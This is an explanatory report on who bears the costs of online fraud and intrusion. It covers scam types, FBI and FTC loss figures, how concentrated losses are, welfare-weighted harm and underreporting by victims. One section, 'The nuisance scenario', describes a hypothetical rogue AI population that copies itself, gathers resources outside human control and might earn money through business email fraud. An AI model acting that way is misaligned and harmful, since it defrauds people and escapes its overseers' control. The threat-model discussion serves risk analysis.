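# Who bears the costs of endemic online fraud and intrusion

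## What are endemic online fraud and intrusion, and who can end up paying?

Online fraud, or scamming, is the use of digital channels to deceive a person or an organisation into handing over money or data. Intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system or account, whatever the intruder then does with it. Both are endemic in rich countries, meaning that they happen all the time, at a level that varies from year to year, without any one large event behind them. By 2019, about half of all property crime, by both number of offences and value, took place online, according to *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a review that draws on victim surveys. The review also discusses NotPetya, a worm that state actors released and that caused large accidental losses at companies. Unlike that single event, endemic fraud resembles burglary in that most people expect it to continue next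 year and have arranged their lives around it.

### The main kinds

In an investment scam, victims believe they are buying an asset. The largest type uses cryptocurrency, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes its usual course. A stranger contacts the victim by text message, social network or dating app, then moves the conversation to a messaging service, where a group of supposed insiders gives tips. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which displays fake profits. The scammers offer loans so that the victim can put in more. When the victim tries to withdraw, the scammers demand taxes and fees, collect those too, and disappear. Agents warned 3,780 victims of such schemes in 2025 and found that 78% did not know they were being defrauded. One man was about to take $750,000 out of his retirement account.

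In an impersonation scam, the scammer poses as someone the victim already trusts or fears, such as a bank, a government agency or a software company's help desk. A common opening is a fake security alert from the victim's bank that frightens the victim into moving money (Quartz, 2026). In a rarer version, scammers send a courier to the victim's door to collect cash or gold. The FBI received about 725 complaints about this version in 2025, but the losses came to $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint.

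Business email compromise (BEC) diverts a payment that the victim was going to make anyway. The offender hijacks or imitates an email account that the payer trusts and sends new bank details. Despite the crime's name, its victims include private house buyers. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was closing on a property received instructions to wire more than $1.3 million, apparently from the title company, which handles such closings. The owner of the receiving bank account had fallen for a different scam and was following orders to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account.

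In a ransomware attack, an intruder locks or steals data and demands payment to restore the data or keep them private. An ordinary case would be an estate-planning practice finding its client files encrypted. The FBI received more than 1,400 ransomware complaints in 2025 from organisations outside critical infrastructure. Legal services were the largest group, just ahead of contractors such as electricians.

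In an account takeover, the offender gets into the victim's existing account and empties it, often after posing as the bank's support staff to get the login. One incident can involve 50 or more transfers to accounts at several banks at once, which makes the money hard to trace.

Many crimes combine fraud, which deceives a person, with intrusion, which breaks into a machine. BEC may begin with a break-in to a mailbox or with only a lookalike address. For working out who pays, it is more useful to distinguish payments made by the thief from payments made by the victim. When the victim is deceived into personally ordering the transfer, the crime is authorised payment fraud. Investment scams and most BEC are of this kind, while in account takeover the thief usually makes the payment. The rules on who must bear the loss often depend on this difference.

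### Four types of cost

The money that leaves a victim's account is only part of what a crime costs. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, provides a standard way of dividing up the rest. The UK Ministry of Defence requested the study after a report for the Cabinet Office met with widespread disbelief. That report had put the national cost of cybercrime at £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of GDP, and most of that sum was supposed losses to companies from espionage and stolen business secrets. The new study separated what researchers could measure from what they could only guess, and grouped costs under four headings.

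Criminal revenue is the gross amount that offenders take. It is mostly the part of victims' losses that reaches the offenders, usually the smaller part, so nobody pays it as a separate cost. Anderson and colleagues draw a comparison with a thief who strips the copper wire from a railway signalling system, earning a little cash but leaving damage that costs tens of thousands to repair.

Direct loss covers everything a victim suffers because of the crime: the stolen money, the hours spent resetting accounts, the purchases put off while the account is empty, and distress. The paper's definition includes distress, but its figures do not, because distress is hard to measure and victims generally cannot sue for it. Leaving it out is reasonable for a national total, but it makes the figures a poor guide to what fraud does to its victims.

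The victim bears the direct loss first and may then pass it to somebody else. For example, when a customer disputes a card payment made without a PIN, the bank routinely takes the money back from the merchant. A merchant may wrongly claim that the customer did use a PIN, which pushes the loss back to the bank and eventually to the cardholder. If the bank wrongly rejects a customer's claim, the customer bears the loss and the bank's statistics omit it. For these reasons, Anderson and colleagues treated the British payment industry's figure for online card fraud in 2010, £135 million, as a lower bound. They also suspected that part of the fall in banks' reported losses after 2008 came from banks shifting liability to merchants and cardholders. They point out that even the phrase "identity theft" helps shift liability to customers, since it implies that the thief took the customer's identity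 and not the bank's money.

Sometimes a quick report undoes the loss. In 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to freeze suspect transfers acted in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. The Oregon bank recalled the city's $6 million because the Missouri case had already drawn attention to the receiving account. But 3,900 incidents is very few compared with the million complaints the FBI received that year.

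Indirect loss is the cost to society of a type of crime existing, whether or not any given attempt succeeds. If people distrust online banking, banks must keep paying for branches and cheque clearing, and citizens use electronic public services less. Owners of infected computers pay to have them cleaned. No one can assign these costs to particular victims.

Defence cost is the cost of preventing fraud and intrusion. It includes spam filters, antivirus software, staff training, fraud detection and police work, and the nuisance of losing an important message in a spam folder. Firms, internet providers, taxpayers and ordinary users all bear it, even if no criminal has ever attacked them. Spending on defence can far exceed what criminals earn. One botnet (a network of hijacked computers) sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million, while worldwide spending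 on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

The cost to society, in this scheme, is the sum of direct loss, indirect loss and defence cost, and excludes criminal revenue. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, by six of the eight original authors and three new colleagues, repeated the exercise and found much the same picture. Tax and welfare fraud, old crimes that now pass through computers, cost the typical citizen in the low hundreds of dollars or euros a year. Payment fraud and similar offences cost tens, and the purely new computer crimes cost tens of cents. Defence against the infrastructure behind the last two groups cost tens of dollars. The ordering held although the mix of crimes had changed. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), the research team's summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, lists business email compromise, ransomware and authorised payment fraud among the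 new or growing offences.

Both studies concluded that society should spend less on anticipating cybercrime and more on catching criminals. That follows if the aim is to reduce the total cost. But the cost per citizen is an average, so it would be the same whether every citizen lost forty dollars or one in a thousand lost forty thousand and the rest lost nothing.

### How large the problem was in 2025

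The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects reports of online crime from the public through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). For 2025, it counted 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in reported losses, with losses up 26% from the year before. Fraud accounted for about 85% of those losses. The table lists the kinds of crime described above, and I calculated the last column by division.

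| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints | Reported loss | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Tech or customer support impersonation | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $0.80 billion | $24,600 |
| Account takeover | about 4,700 | $0.36 billion | about $76,500 |
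| Ransomware | 3,611 | $0.03 billion | $9,000 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,700 |

Account takeover is not a separate category in the FBI's scheme, so its cases also appear under other headings, perhaps including some in this table. In the ransomware row, an attack looks cheaper than a fake call from a help desk because of how the FBI counts losses. It normally leaves out lost business, staff time, wages, files, equipment and the fees of outside specialists, and it warns that some organisations report no loss figure at all. The total therefore covers only part of the direct loss, which may be the least important part for a business that cannot work for two weeks.

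The other national count comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losses of $15.9 billion. The FTC's count includes three times as many reports as the FBI's, but its total for reported losses is only about three-quarters as large.

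Much of the gap comes from differences in who reports and what they report. The FTC's figure covers fraud against consumers, whether online or through a telemarketing call. The FBI's covers internet crime against companies and public bodies as well as individuals. BEC alone adds $3 billion to the FBI's figure, and complainants outside the United States add almost $1.6 billion. Many reports to the FTC also involve no loss. Quartz notes that roughly four in five people who complained of an imposter scam had lost nothing.

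The two counts also overlap. Nearly 180 organisations, including IC3, contribute to the shared database where the FTC keeps its reports, so someone who tells the FBI about a fake trading platform may appear in both totals. The FTC's investment losses ($7.9 billion) and the FBI's ($8.6 billion) probably cover many of the same people. The FTC's statement does not give the size of the overlap, so adding the two totals to get $36.8 billion would be wrong by an unknown amount. The FBI's total is the better starting point here because it includes organisations and intrusions.

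The reported loss is small relative to the economy. US output in 2025 was roughly $30 trillion and the country had roughly 270 million adults, so the loss was about 0.07% of GDP, or about $77 per adult (about $71 without the losses of complainants abroad). Unreported losses make the true figure higher, possibly by a great deal, but even the FTC's highest estimate of consumer fraud in 2024, which includes unreported losses, was $195.9 billion, or about 0.7% of GDP.

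Worldwide estimates are of a similar order of magnitude. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, puts the total at about $500 billion a year, a little under half of one per cent of world output. Some $200 billion of this falls on individuals, $200 billion falls on businesses, and $100 billion is spending on defence. The 90% interval is very wide, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The loss figures are extrapolated worldwide from British and American surveys, so the estimate contains almost no direct information about poorer countries.

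Online fraud and intrusion are endemic, but reported losses are still growing. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of complaints to the FBI rose by 27%, from 791,790 to just over a million, while reported losses rose fivefold, from $4.2 billion. The average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to about $20,700. Changes in who reports could explain some of this. The FTC's total for reported losses has also risen every year since 2020, which the agency attributes largely to a sharp increase in people who report losing $100,000 or more. This evidence suggests that the crime has spread slowly while very large losses have become much more common.

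### The nuisance scenario

AI systems could one day add to this background. A rogue AI population is a set of AI systems that run, copy themselves and obtain resources outside anyone's control. In an analysis of this hypothetical threat, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found no decisive barriers to the growth of such a population, even at a scale equivalent to thousands or millions of people. It thought BEC was one way the systems might earn money. Much writing about uncontrolled AI concerns catastrophe, but in the milder nuisance scenario a rogue AI population persists and does harm without ever threatening society as a whole. It would then be endemic in the same sense as fraud is now. If, purely for illustration, it raised reported American losses by a tenth, the total would go from 0.07% of GDP to about 0.08%, a change that would be hard to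 detect in national accounts.

"Nuisance" describes that total. The man with $750,000 in his retirement account, a town that wires away $6 million and a hospital that loses its records each face their own loss, not the total. Can society absorb the total without much trouble even if some of the people and organisations within it cannot absorb their own losses?

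## How can a total hide concentrated harm, and how is concentration measured?

In 2024 the FTC received 109,580 reports from Americans aged 60 and over who had lost money to fraud. Their losses came to nearly $2.4 billion, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress. That works out to a mean loss of about $21,900 per report. The median loss was $900, so half of these people lost less than that.

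The mean is 24 times the median because a few losses were very large. About 77% of the reports were for losses under $10,000, so most victims lost less than half the mean. The 5,125 people who lost more than $100,000 filed 5% of the reports and bore 68% of the losses, an average of roughly $320,000 each. Without them, the mean would fall to about $7,300.

Economists call a figure like that 68% a top share, and it is the most direct measure of concentration. Among people of all ages, the 13% who lost $10,000 or more bore 93% of the losses. Losses under $1,000 added up to $154 million, about 1% of the total.

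Each of these measures misses something. Older Americans' reported losses rose by about a quarter in 2025, to some $3 billion, but their median loss stayed at about $900, as Money Talks News reported in *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026). The median alone would not have revealed the increase. The mean is sensitive to large losses, but it could rise because everyone lost slightly more or because a few people lost everything. A top share shows how unevenly a loss is distributed, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

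Fraud losses have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but still make up much of the total. Height does not work like this, since nobody is a hundred times taller than anybody else. Wealth does, and Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, use it as their benchmark. They model a heavy tail with the Pareto distribution, in which the top fraction P of people holds a fraction W of the total:

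W = P^((α−2)/(α−1)), where α is greater than 2.

The number α controls how quickly large values become rare. At α = 2.32, which roughly fits American household wealth, the top 1% hold about a third of the wealth. As α falls towards 2, their share approaches 100%. Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley estimated α from the ratio of mean to median. In an older set of FBI complaints, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median was $575. That ratio of 9.7 implies that the top 1% of complainants bore 78% of the losses.

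That method can overestimate concentration. For the older adults in the FTC's 2024 data, a ratio of 24 would imply that the top 5% bore about 94% of the losses, but they bore 68%. The ratio is a good warning sign, but top shares are better evidence where an agency publishes them.

### How a few answers can decide a survey total

Concentration also makes totals unreliable. Many estimates of fraud come from surveys, because most victims never report it to an authority. If researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate losses among 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 then adds $10 billion to the national estimate, and usually nobody checks the claim.

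In 2006, the FTC surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft. The analysts discarded two answers, one as "not identity theft" and the other as inconsistent with the record. One respondent had claimed $999,999 for stolen intellectual property. Florêncio and Herley report that keeping both answers would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of $15.6 billion, bringing it to about $53 billion. The FTC's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so the apparent collapse and recovery of identity theft may be largely the result of discarding two answers.

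Errors in reported losses do not cancel out, because a victim who forgets a loss can lower the total only by the amount of that loss, while one who exaggerates can raise it by any amount. The problem is worse when victims are rare. If 2% of the population are victims, a survey of 1,000 people will include about 20 of them. If losses among those 20 are as concentrated as American wealth, about half of the estimate will come from one person.

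The US Survey of Consumer Finances gets a clearer, though still incomplete, picture of the largest fortunes by adding a separate sample of very rich households. Fraud surveys can't do the same because no list exists of people who lost large sums to fraud and told nobody. Florêncio and Herley calculate that a survey of phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or account details) would need over a million respondents to be as accurate as a survey of 56,480 was for credit card fraud.

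"Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys" concludes that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the findings of cybercrime surveys. That seems about right for totals and means, but it is too harsh for medians, which one wild answer barely changes. Estimates of the number of victims fall in between. One false answer has little effect on them, but if victims are five times as likely as other people to answer the survey, the estimated share of victims will be about five times too high. GovAI's survey-based figure for worldwide losses is exposed to all of these problems, so its very wide interval is appropriate.

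The FTC adds up complaints rather than extrapolating from a sample, so a false report of a $50,000 loss raises its total by only $50,000. But when the agency estimates unreported losses, the result again depends heavily on how it treats large losses. For older adults in 2024, its estimates range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The low figure assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it, and the high figure assumes that very few did.

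### The choice of denominator

About 80 million Americans are aged 60 or over, so the $2.4 billion in reported losses averages about $30 for each of them, but $21,900 per report of a loss. The $30 figure is roughly what each older American would have to pay to reimburse every reported loss in the group, but it does not describe what happens to a victim.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between groups. Older adults reported losing money less often than younger adults did, but their median loss was higher, so they can look either safer or less safe.

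The Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives both an average loss of $1,009 per household and a loss of $38,500 per reported incident among people over 60. The household figure includes an estimate of unreported losses and divides the total among all households, most of which presumably lost nothing that year. The incident figure covers only older people who lost money and reported it to the FBI. Neither figure is a typical loss, and the two are not directly comparable.

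Neither denominator accounts for what the victim had to begin with. The median loss of $900 is half a month's income for someone living on $1,800 a month, but less than a $2 million portfolio may gain or lose on an ordinary day. Among organisations, a mistaken payment of $6 million is 60% of a year's spending for a town with a $10 million budget and 0.06% for a city with a $10 billion budget. The most informative figure is therefore the loss as a share of the victim's income, wealth or operating budget. It is also the hardest to find, because the FTC's loss figures are in dollars and do not show what victims earned or owned.

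### A threshold for catastrophic loss

Health economists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since a medical bill that one family hardly notices can force another to stop paying rent. They call out-of-pocket health spending catastrophic when it exceeds a set share of a household's budget, and they count the households above that threshold. Until 2025 the United Nations used two thresholds in its Sustainable Development Goals, 10% and 25% of total household spending or income.

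This approach gives a first test of whether the harm from fraud is intolerable for a group, which is how many of its members lose more than 10%, or more than 25%, of a year's budget. The FTC's figures allow a rough answer even without data on income. A loss of $10,000 is more than 10% of the annual budget of any household that spends less than $100,000, and more than 25% for any household that spends less than $40,000. About 23% of the older adults who reported a loss in 2024 lost at least $10,000. The 5% who lost over $100,000 lost more than 25% of a year's budget unless they were spending more than $400,000 a year.

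These are shares of people who reported losing money, a small minority of the population. The 24,804 reports of losses of $10,000 or more amount to about 3 per 10,000 older Americans. Counting unreported losses would raise that number, perhaps several times over, but catastrophic loss would still be rare among older Americans.

A flat percentage can seriously misrepresent which households are hit hardest, though. *Catastrophic health spending in Europe* (Cylus, Thomson and Evetovits, 2018) compared four ways of measuring catastrophic spending in household surveys from 14 countries. In many countries, the richest fifth of households were more likely than the poorest fifth to count as catastrophic spenders under the flat 10% and 25% thresholds. When the threshold was instead 40% of what remained after subtracting a standard amount for food, housing and utilities, the poorest fifth were the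 most likely to count as catastrophic spenders in all 14 countries.

Poor households have already committed most of their budget to necessities. Some had too little for basic needs even before they paid for health care. These households spent an average of between 1.4% and 12% of their budgets on health, depending on the country. In 13 of the 14 countries the average was below 10%, so a flat 10% threshold would have missed the typical household in this group, even though these households had the least to spare.

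The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new definition of financial hardship from health spending in March 2025, according to P4H, a health-financing network. WHO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025) explains that health spending now counts as a source of hardship when it exceeds 40% of a household's discretionary budget, which is its total consumption or income minus a poverty line. That line rises with a country's median living standard. If the same test were applied to fraud losses, with a poverty line of $14,000 a year, a person living on $20,000 would have a discretionary budget of $6,000, and a loss above $2,400 would count as a source of hardship. For a person living on $100,000, the threshold would be $34,400. For someone at or below the poverty line, any loss would count.

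This version suits fraud better than a flat percentage because it counts a small loss that leaves a poor victim unable to buy food. But people usually pay for health care out of a budget, whereas a large fraud often takes savings, and a retired person may lose $320,000 without any immediate fall in income. If that money had to last 20 years, losing it would mean spending $16,000 less each year, ignoring interest. For someone who had planned to live on $50,000 a year, that is a 32% cut. Any test for older victims should therefore consider wealth as well as income.

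All such thresholds are arbitrary, as Cylus and colleagues acknowledge, and people just below the line are not counted. WHO defends its single cut-off by arguing that moving it changes the measured level of hardship but not the trend over time. That is reassuring for tracking progress, but less so for judging whether the present level is intolerable.

### Weighting losses by their effect on welfare

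A threshold also treats a victim who loses 26% of a budget the same as one who loses all of it. Welfare weighting, the second test, can tell them apart. It converts money into utility, a measure of how well off a person is, before adding anything up. A standard formula gives someone who consumes c dollars' worth of goods and services a year a utility of

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or ln c when η = 1.

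The parameter η (eta) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person becomes richer. At η = 0 a dollar is worth the same to everyone, so adding up utility gives the same ranking as adding up money. At η = 1 a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much, and at η = 2 it is worth four times as much.

Suppose 1,000 people each consume $50,000 a year and together lose $40,000 to fraud. The table shows the total loss of utility when that sum falls on different numbers of people, as a multiple of the loss of utility when everyone loses $40.

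| η | 1,000 people lose $40 each | 8 people lose $5,000 each | 2 people lose $20,000 each | 1 person loses $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 15 |

At η = 2, one person's loss of $40,000 does as much harm as taking about $200 from each of the 1,000 people, or $200,000 altogether. An official who looked only at the $40,000 total would underestimate the harm by a factor of five. At η = 1, the factor is two. Policy analysts often use values between 1 and 2, but the choice cannot rest on evidence alone, because it also depends on how much priority a society wants to give people who are badly off.

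In the second column of losses, eight people lose $5,000 each. Fewer than 1% of the population bear the whole loss, yet the harm is only slightly greater than if everyone had shared it, whatever the value of η. Concentration by itself adds little harm, but it becomes serious when the loss takes away a large part of what the victim lives on.

The same loss is therefore far worse for a poorer victim. If η = 1, losing $1,000 does about five times as much harm to someone who consumes $10,000 a year as to someone who consumes $50,000. If η = 2, it does about 27 times as much. A dollar total, by contrast, gives most weight to people who had a lot of money to lose.

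The table assumes that the victim absorbs the whole loss within a year. Someone who could spread the $40,000 over 20 years, by drawing on savings or borrowing, would give up $2,000 a year. At η = 2, the multiple would then fall from 5 to about 1.04 (again ignoring interest). The retired person who lost $320,000 and now has to live on $34,000 a year instead of $50,000 has a multiple of about 1.5. The argument from concentration is therefore weaker when victims can spread their losses, and the worst cases are probably people who have no savings or credit to fall back on and people who have lost nearly everything they had.

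For that last group, the formula gives a result few people would accept. If η is 1 or more, the loss of utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so one person's loss of everything would outweigh any number of smaller losses. In a rich country, a state pension, benefits or relatives usually keep consumption from falling that far, so the calculated harm depends heavily on how much they provide.

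Neither test can show that a level of fraud is intolerable unless someone also decides what share of a group may suffer catastrophic losses each year, or how large the weighted loss may become. To apply either test, that person has to state the limit as a number.

### The argument from compensation

An economist might object that this confuses two separate problems, how large the total loss is and who bears it. If the total is small, everyone else can afford to compensate the victims. In the example above, 1,000 people could each put $40 into a fund to repay the person who lost $40,000, which would turn the last column of the table into the first. Nationally, repaying every loss reported to the FBI in 2025 would have cost about $77 per American adult. On this view, fraud policy should minimize the total, and insurance, taxes and benefits should determine who bears it. The related Kaldor–Hicks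 criterion treats a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do.

The objection is right that ruinous losses are partly a failure of insurance. A country that reliably repaid victims could have a lot of fraud without leaving many people destitute. But victims who are not repaid are equally badly off whether or not anyone could have afforded to repay them, so the last column of the table still describes the outcome. Reimbursement rules differ between countries and types of payment. American tax law can also add to the loss. *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that people who withdraw money from a tax-deferred retirement account may owe income tax on it even after a scammer has taken it.

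Efficiency and distribution are also harder to separate than the objection assumes. Guaranteeing full repayment might make some people less careful and would attract false claims, so the total could rise. Repayment that arrives two years later does not undo an eviction in the meantime, and a fund cannot repay victims who never report their losses.

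## Who reports, and how much is missing from the figures?

Americans reported losing $12.8 billion to fraud in 2024. The FTC estimates that they actually lost between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion. The low and high estimates use the same reports and differ only in what the agency assumes about people who lost $10,000 or more and never told an authority.

### The FTC's correction, step by step

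The method depends on the reporting rate, which is the share of victims, or of losses, that appears in an authority's records. If one victim in fifty reports, and their losses are typical, actual losses are fifty times reported losses. The agency therefore divides each group of reported losses by the rate it assumes for that group.

The high estimate splits losses into two groups by size. Reported losses under $1,000 came to $154 million, which implies actual losses of $7.7 billion if 2.0% were reported. All larger reported losses came to $12.6 billion, which implies about $188 billion if 6.7% were reported. Together they come to $195.9 billion, allowing for rounding.

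The low estimate splits the second group at $10,000. Reported losses between $1,000 and $10,000 came to $791 million, which at a 6.7% reporting rate implies $11.8 billion in actual losses. Reported losses of $10,000 or more also happened to come to $11.8 billion, which the agency leaves unadjusted because it assumes that every victim in this range reported. Adding the first group brings the low estimate to $31.3 billion.

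So the whole gap between the two estimates comes from one number, the reporting rate for large losses. If that rate is r, total losses in billions of dollars are

19.5 + 11.8 / r.

| Share of losses of $10,000 or more that victims report | Estimated fraud losses in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 100% (FTC's low estimate) | $31 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 25% | $67 billion |
| 10% | $138 billion |
| 6.7% (FTC's high estimate) | $196 billion |
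| 3% | $413 billion |

The estimate barely changes at the top of the table but changes sharply at the bottom. A reporting rate of 100% is certainly wrong, and the FTC calls the resulting estimate "very conservative". But the true rate could also be below 6.7%, in which case the total would be more than $195.9 billion.

For adults aged 60 and over, the same method gives $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. Even the low figure depends partly on guesses about age. Older people who gave their age reported losses of $2.4 billion, but the calculation starts from about $5.3 billion. To reach that figure, the agency assumed that people who left the age question blank had the same mix of ages as others who lost similar amounts, and it added losses from some complaints to the FBI.

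*Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) and IBTimes UK give a range of $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion for older adults' losses in 2025. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) puts the lower end at $13.5 billion, which is probably a slip and makes no practical difference. The upper end rose by 47% in a year, while the losses older people reported rose by only a quarter. One likely reason is the FBI complaints, in which older people's reported losses rose by more than 60%, according to the Consumer Federation of America.

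News coverage often omits the lower estimate. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* gives only the $195.9 billion for 2024, and the National Law Review gives only the $119.5 billion for 2025. Both say losses could have been "as high as" these amounts, which is fair, but readers would not learn that the FTC's low estimate is less than a sixth of its high one.

The unknown reporting rate also affects estimates of how many people suffer large losses. About 3 in 10,000 older Americans reported losing $10,000 or more in 2024. If only 6.7% of such victims report, the true figure is about 46 in 10,000, and higher still once older victims whose reports gave no age are included.

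### Where the reporting rates come from

The FTC cites two studies of how often victims report. K. B. Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) used several surveys in which the agency asked people about frauds they had experienced. According to the FTC's summary, 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or to a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes complaints about companies. About 2.6% complained to the government and 2.3% to a Bureau.

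Surveys can reach people who never complained officially, but these surveys mostly found small frauds. In the 2017 survey, the median loss was $100, and three-quarters of victims lost $250 or less. Such losses are a poor guide to cases in which someone has lost a retirement fund, and the FTC does not use the 4.8% reporting rate in its calculation. Dividing all the losses reported in 2024 by 4.8% would give about $266 billion, well above the agency's high estimate.

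The rates the agency does use come from one of its own economists. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2020) identified victims from customer records that investigators had obtained in nine completed law enforcement cases, rather than relying on victims' memories. He then compared these victims with the complaints about the same companies in the FTC's shared database. Raval's 2018 draft lists the cases.

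| Case | Victims | Average loss | Complaints per 100 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (undisclosed industry) | 12,311,307 | $40–$90 | 0.04 |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | 2,010,169 | $30–$40 | 0.07 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | 681,124 | $90 | 0.10 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | 304,493 | $60 | 0.35 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | 69,576 | $110 | 0.73 |
| PHLG (money transfers for imposter scams) | 2,641 | $500 | 10.9 |
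| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | 11,361 | $2,200 | 2.8 |
| Guidance (business coaching) | 6,696 | $1,600–$8,000 | 2.9 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,801 | $2,800 | 14.4 |

A simple average of the first six rows gives the FTC's 2.0%, and a simple average of the last three gives its 6.7%. Both averages depend heavily on a single small case.

For small losses, the PHLG case raises the average reporting rate. About 90% of its complaints went to Western Union or MoneyGram, which had carried the payments. Both firms send reports to the FTC's database, as the agency's testimony to Congress confirms, so the complaints belong in the count. But a victim of a bogus supplement seller has no such company to complain to. Without PHLG, the average falls from 2.0% to about 0.26%, and the estimate of total small losses, based on $154 million reported, rises from $7.7 billion to $60 billion.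 The FTC's low estimate would then be about $84 billion. That is probably too high for fraud in general, because some victims in these cases may never have noticed a $30 charge on their bank statement, whereas most people who send money to a scammer eventually find out.

The case for larger losses is MoneyNow, which had the fewest victims of the nine cases and the highest complaint rate. Counting every victim in the last three cases equally lowers the complaint rate from 6.7% to 3.9% and raises the high estimate to about $330 billion.

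The choice of cases probably makes the reporting rates too high, which would make the FTC's estimates of missing losses too low. Raval included only companies that the FTC had brought a case against, and his statistics required at least 150 complaints about each one. A fraud that nobody complained about could not have entered the sample.

The high estimate could also be too high, because the FTC treats Raval's figure for the share of victims who complain as the share of lost money that is reported. The two shares are equal only if victims who didn't report lost as much on average as those who did. The top group includes losses of both $10,000 and $1 million, and people who lose more may well report more often, which would make the average unreported loss smaller than the average reported one.

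None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, but losses of that size made up 93% of the money reported in 2024. The high estimate therefore applies the reporting rate for frauds like business coaching to fake cryptocurrency platforms. Someone who has lost $300,000 has a strong reason to report it, since reporting offers the only hope of getting the money back, though shame keeps some people silent. For losses of $10,000 or more, a reporting rate between 10% and 50% seems more believable than either of the FTC's assumptions, and would put total losses in 2024 between about $43 billion and $138 billion. That range is a judgement, and no study has measured the rate.

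### Which victims are missing

Raval's main finding is that some kinds of victims are more likely to stay silent than others, so the records misstate who bears the cost as well as understating the total.

Raval matched the postal area of each victim and complainant to census figures. Allowing for other differences between areas, he estimated that complaints per victim were 61% lower in an area where all residents were Black than in one where none were. For Hispanic residents, the figure was 43%. He also estimated that complaints per victim were 31% higher where median household income was twice as high. Estimated complaints per victim were lower in areas with more Black residents in all nine cases, although in three of them the difference could have been due to chance. Because the data describe neighbourhoods, they cannot prove that the Black or Hispanic victims within a neighbourhood were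 the ones who did not complain.

Raval tested several explanations for the gap. If people did not know where to complain, the gap should shrink when they lose thousands of dollars and have good reason to find out. In Black areas it grew, from 52% in the cases with small losses to 80% in those with large ones. In Hispanic areas it shrank from 76% to 47%, but remained substantial. Distrust of government also explains the gap poorly, because Black and Hispanic Americans were slightly more likely than white Americans to say that they trusted government administrators, and complaints to Better Business Bureaus, which are not part of the government, showed a similar pattern. The remaining explanation is lower trust in other people generally. In a long-running national survey, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents.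 Raval considers the evidence for this explanation limited.

Differences in reporting have a large effect on official statistics. In 2015, heavily Black communities filed only slightly more complaints per person than communities with few Black residents, but their implied rate of victimisation was more than three times as high after Raval adjusted for the difference in reporting. Heavily Hispanic communities filed about half as many complaints per person as those with few Hispanic residents, which makes them look safer than they probably are.

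Complaint figures also depend on which agency collects them, so an official who reads only one agency's complaints will get a distorted idea of who needs help. Raval (2019) studied millions of complaints in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* and found more per person in areas that were richer, better educated and more heavily Black. He did not adjust these figures for how many people had been victims. According to his summary of the working paper, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles complaints about banks and lenders, heard from Black areas and college-educated areas far more than the FTC did.

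The FTC's correction applies the same reporting rates to everyone, so it increases the losses of groups that complain readily and groups that do not by the same factor. The published figures therefore probably understate the share of losses in poorer and minority areas.

### Whether an easier form helps

Some victims start a complaint but don't finish it. Grosz and Raval (2025), in *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice*, compared complaints just before and just after the FTC redesigned its reporting website to make complaining easier. Complaints rose by 28%, mainly because more people finished the form. The new complaints were shorter and simpler, which may mean that the redesign brought in less sophisticated consumers.

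But the increase was similar across demographic groups, so the easier form did little to correct the imbalance that Raval had found. This fits his view that the obstacle in minority areas is not mainly a lack of information or convenience. The additional complaints were disproportionately about telemarketing and imposter scams, where people who complain are less likely to have lost money, so a better form adds many reports but relatively little to the total losses reported.

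If a new web page can raise complaints by 28%, a rise of that size in a year does not show that fraud itself has increased. But an effect of that size could not explain the fivefold rise in older people's reported losses since 2020.

### Age

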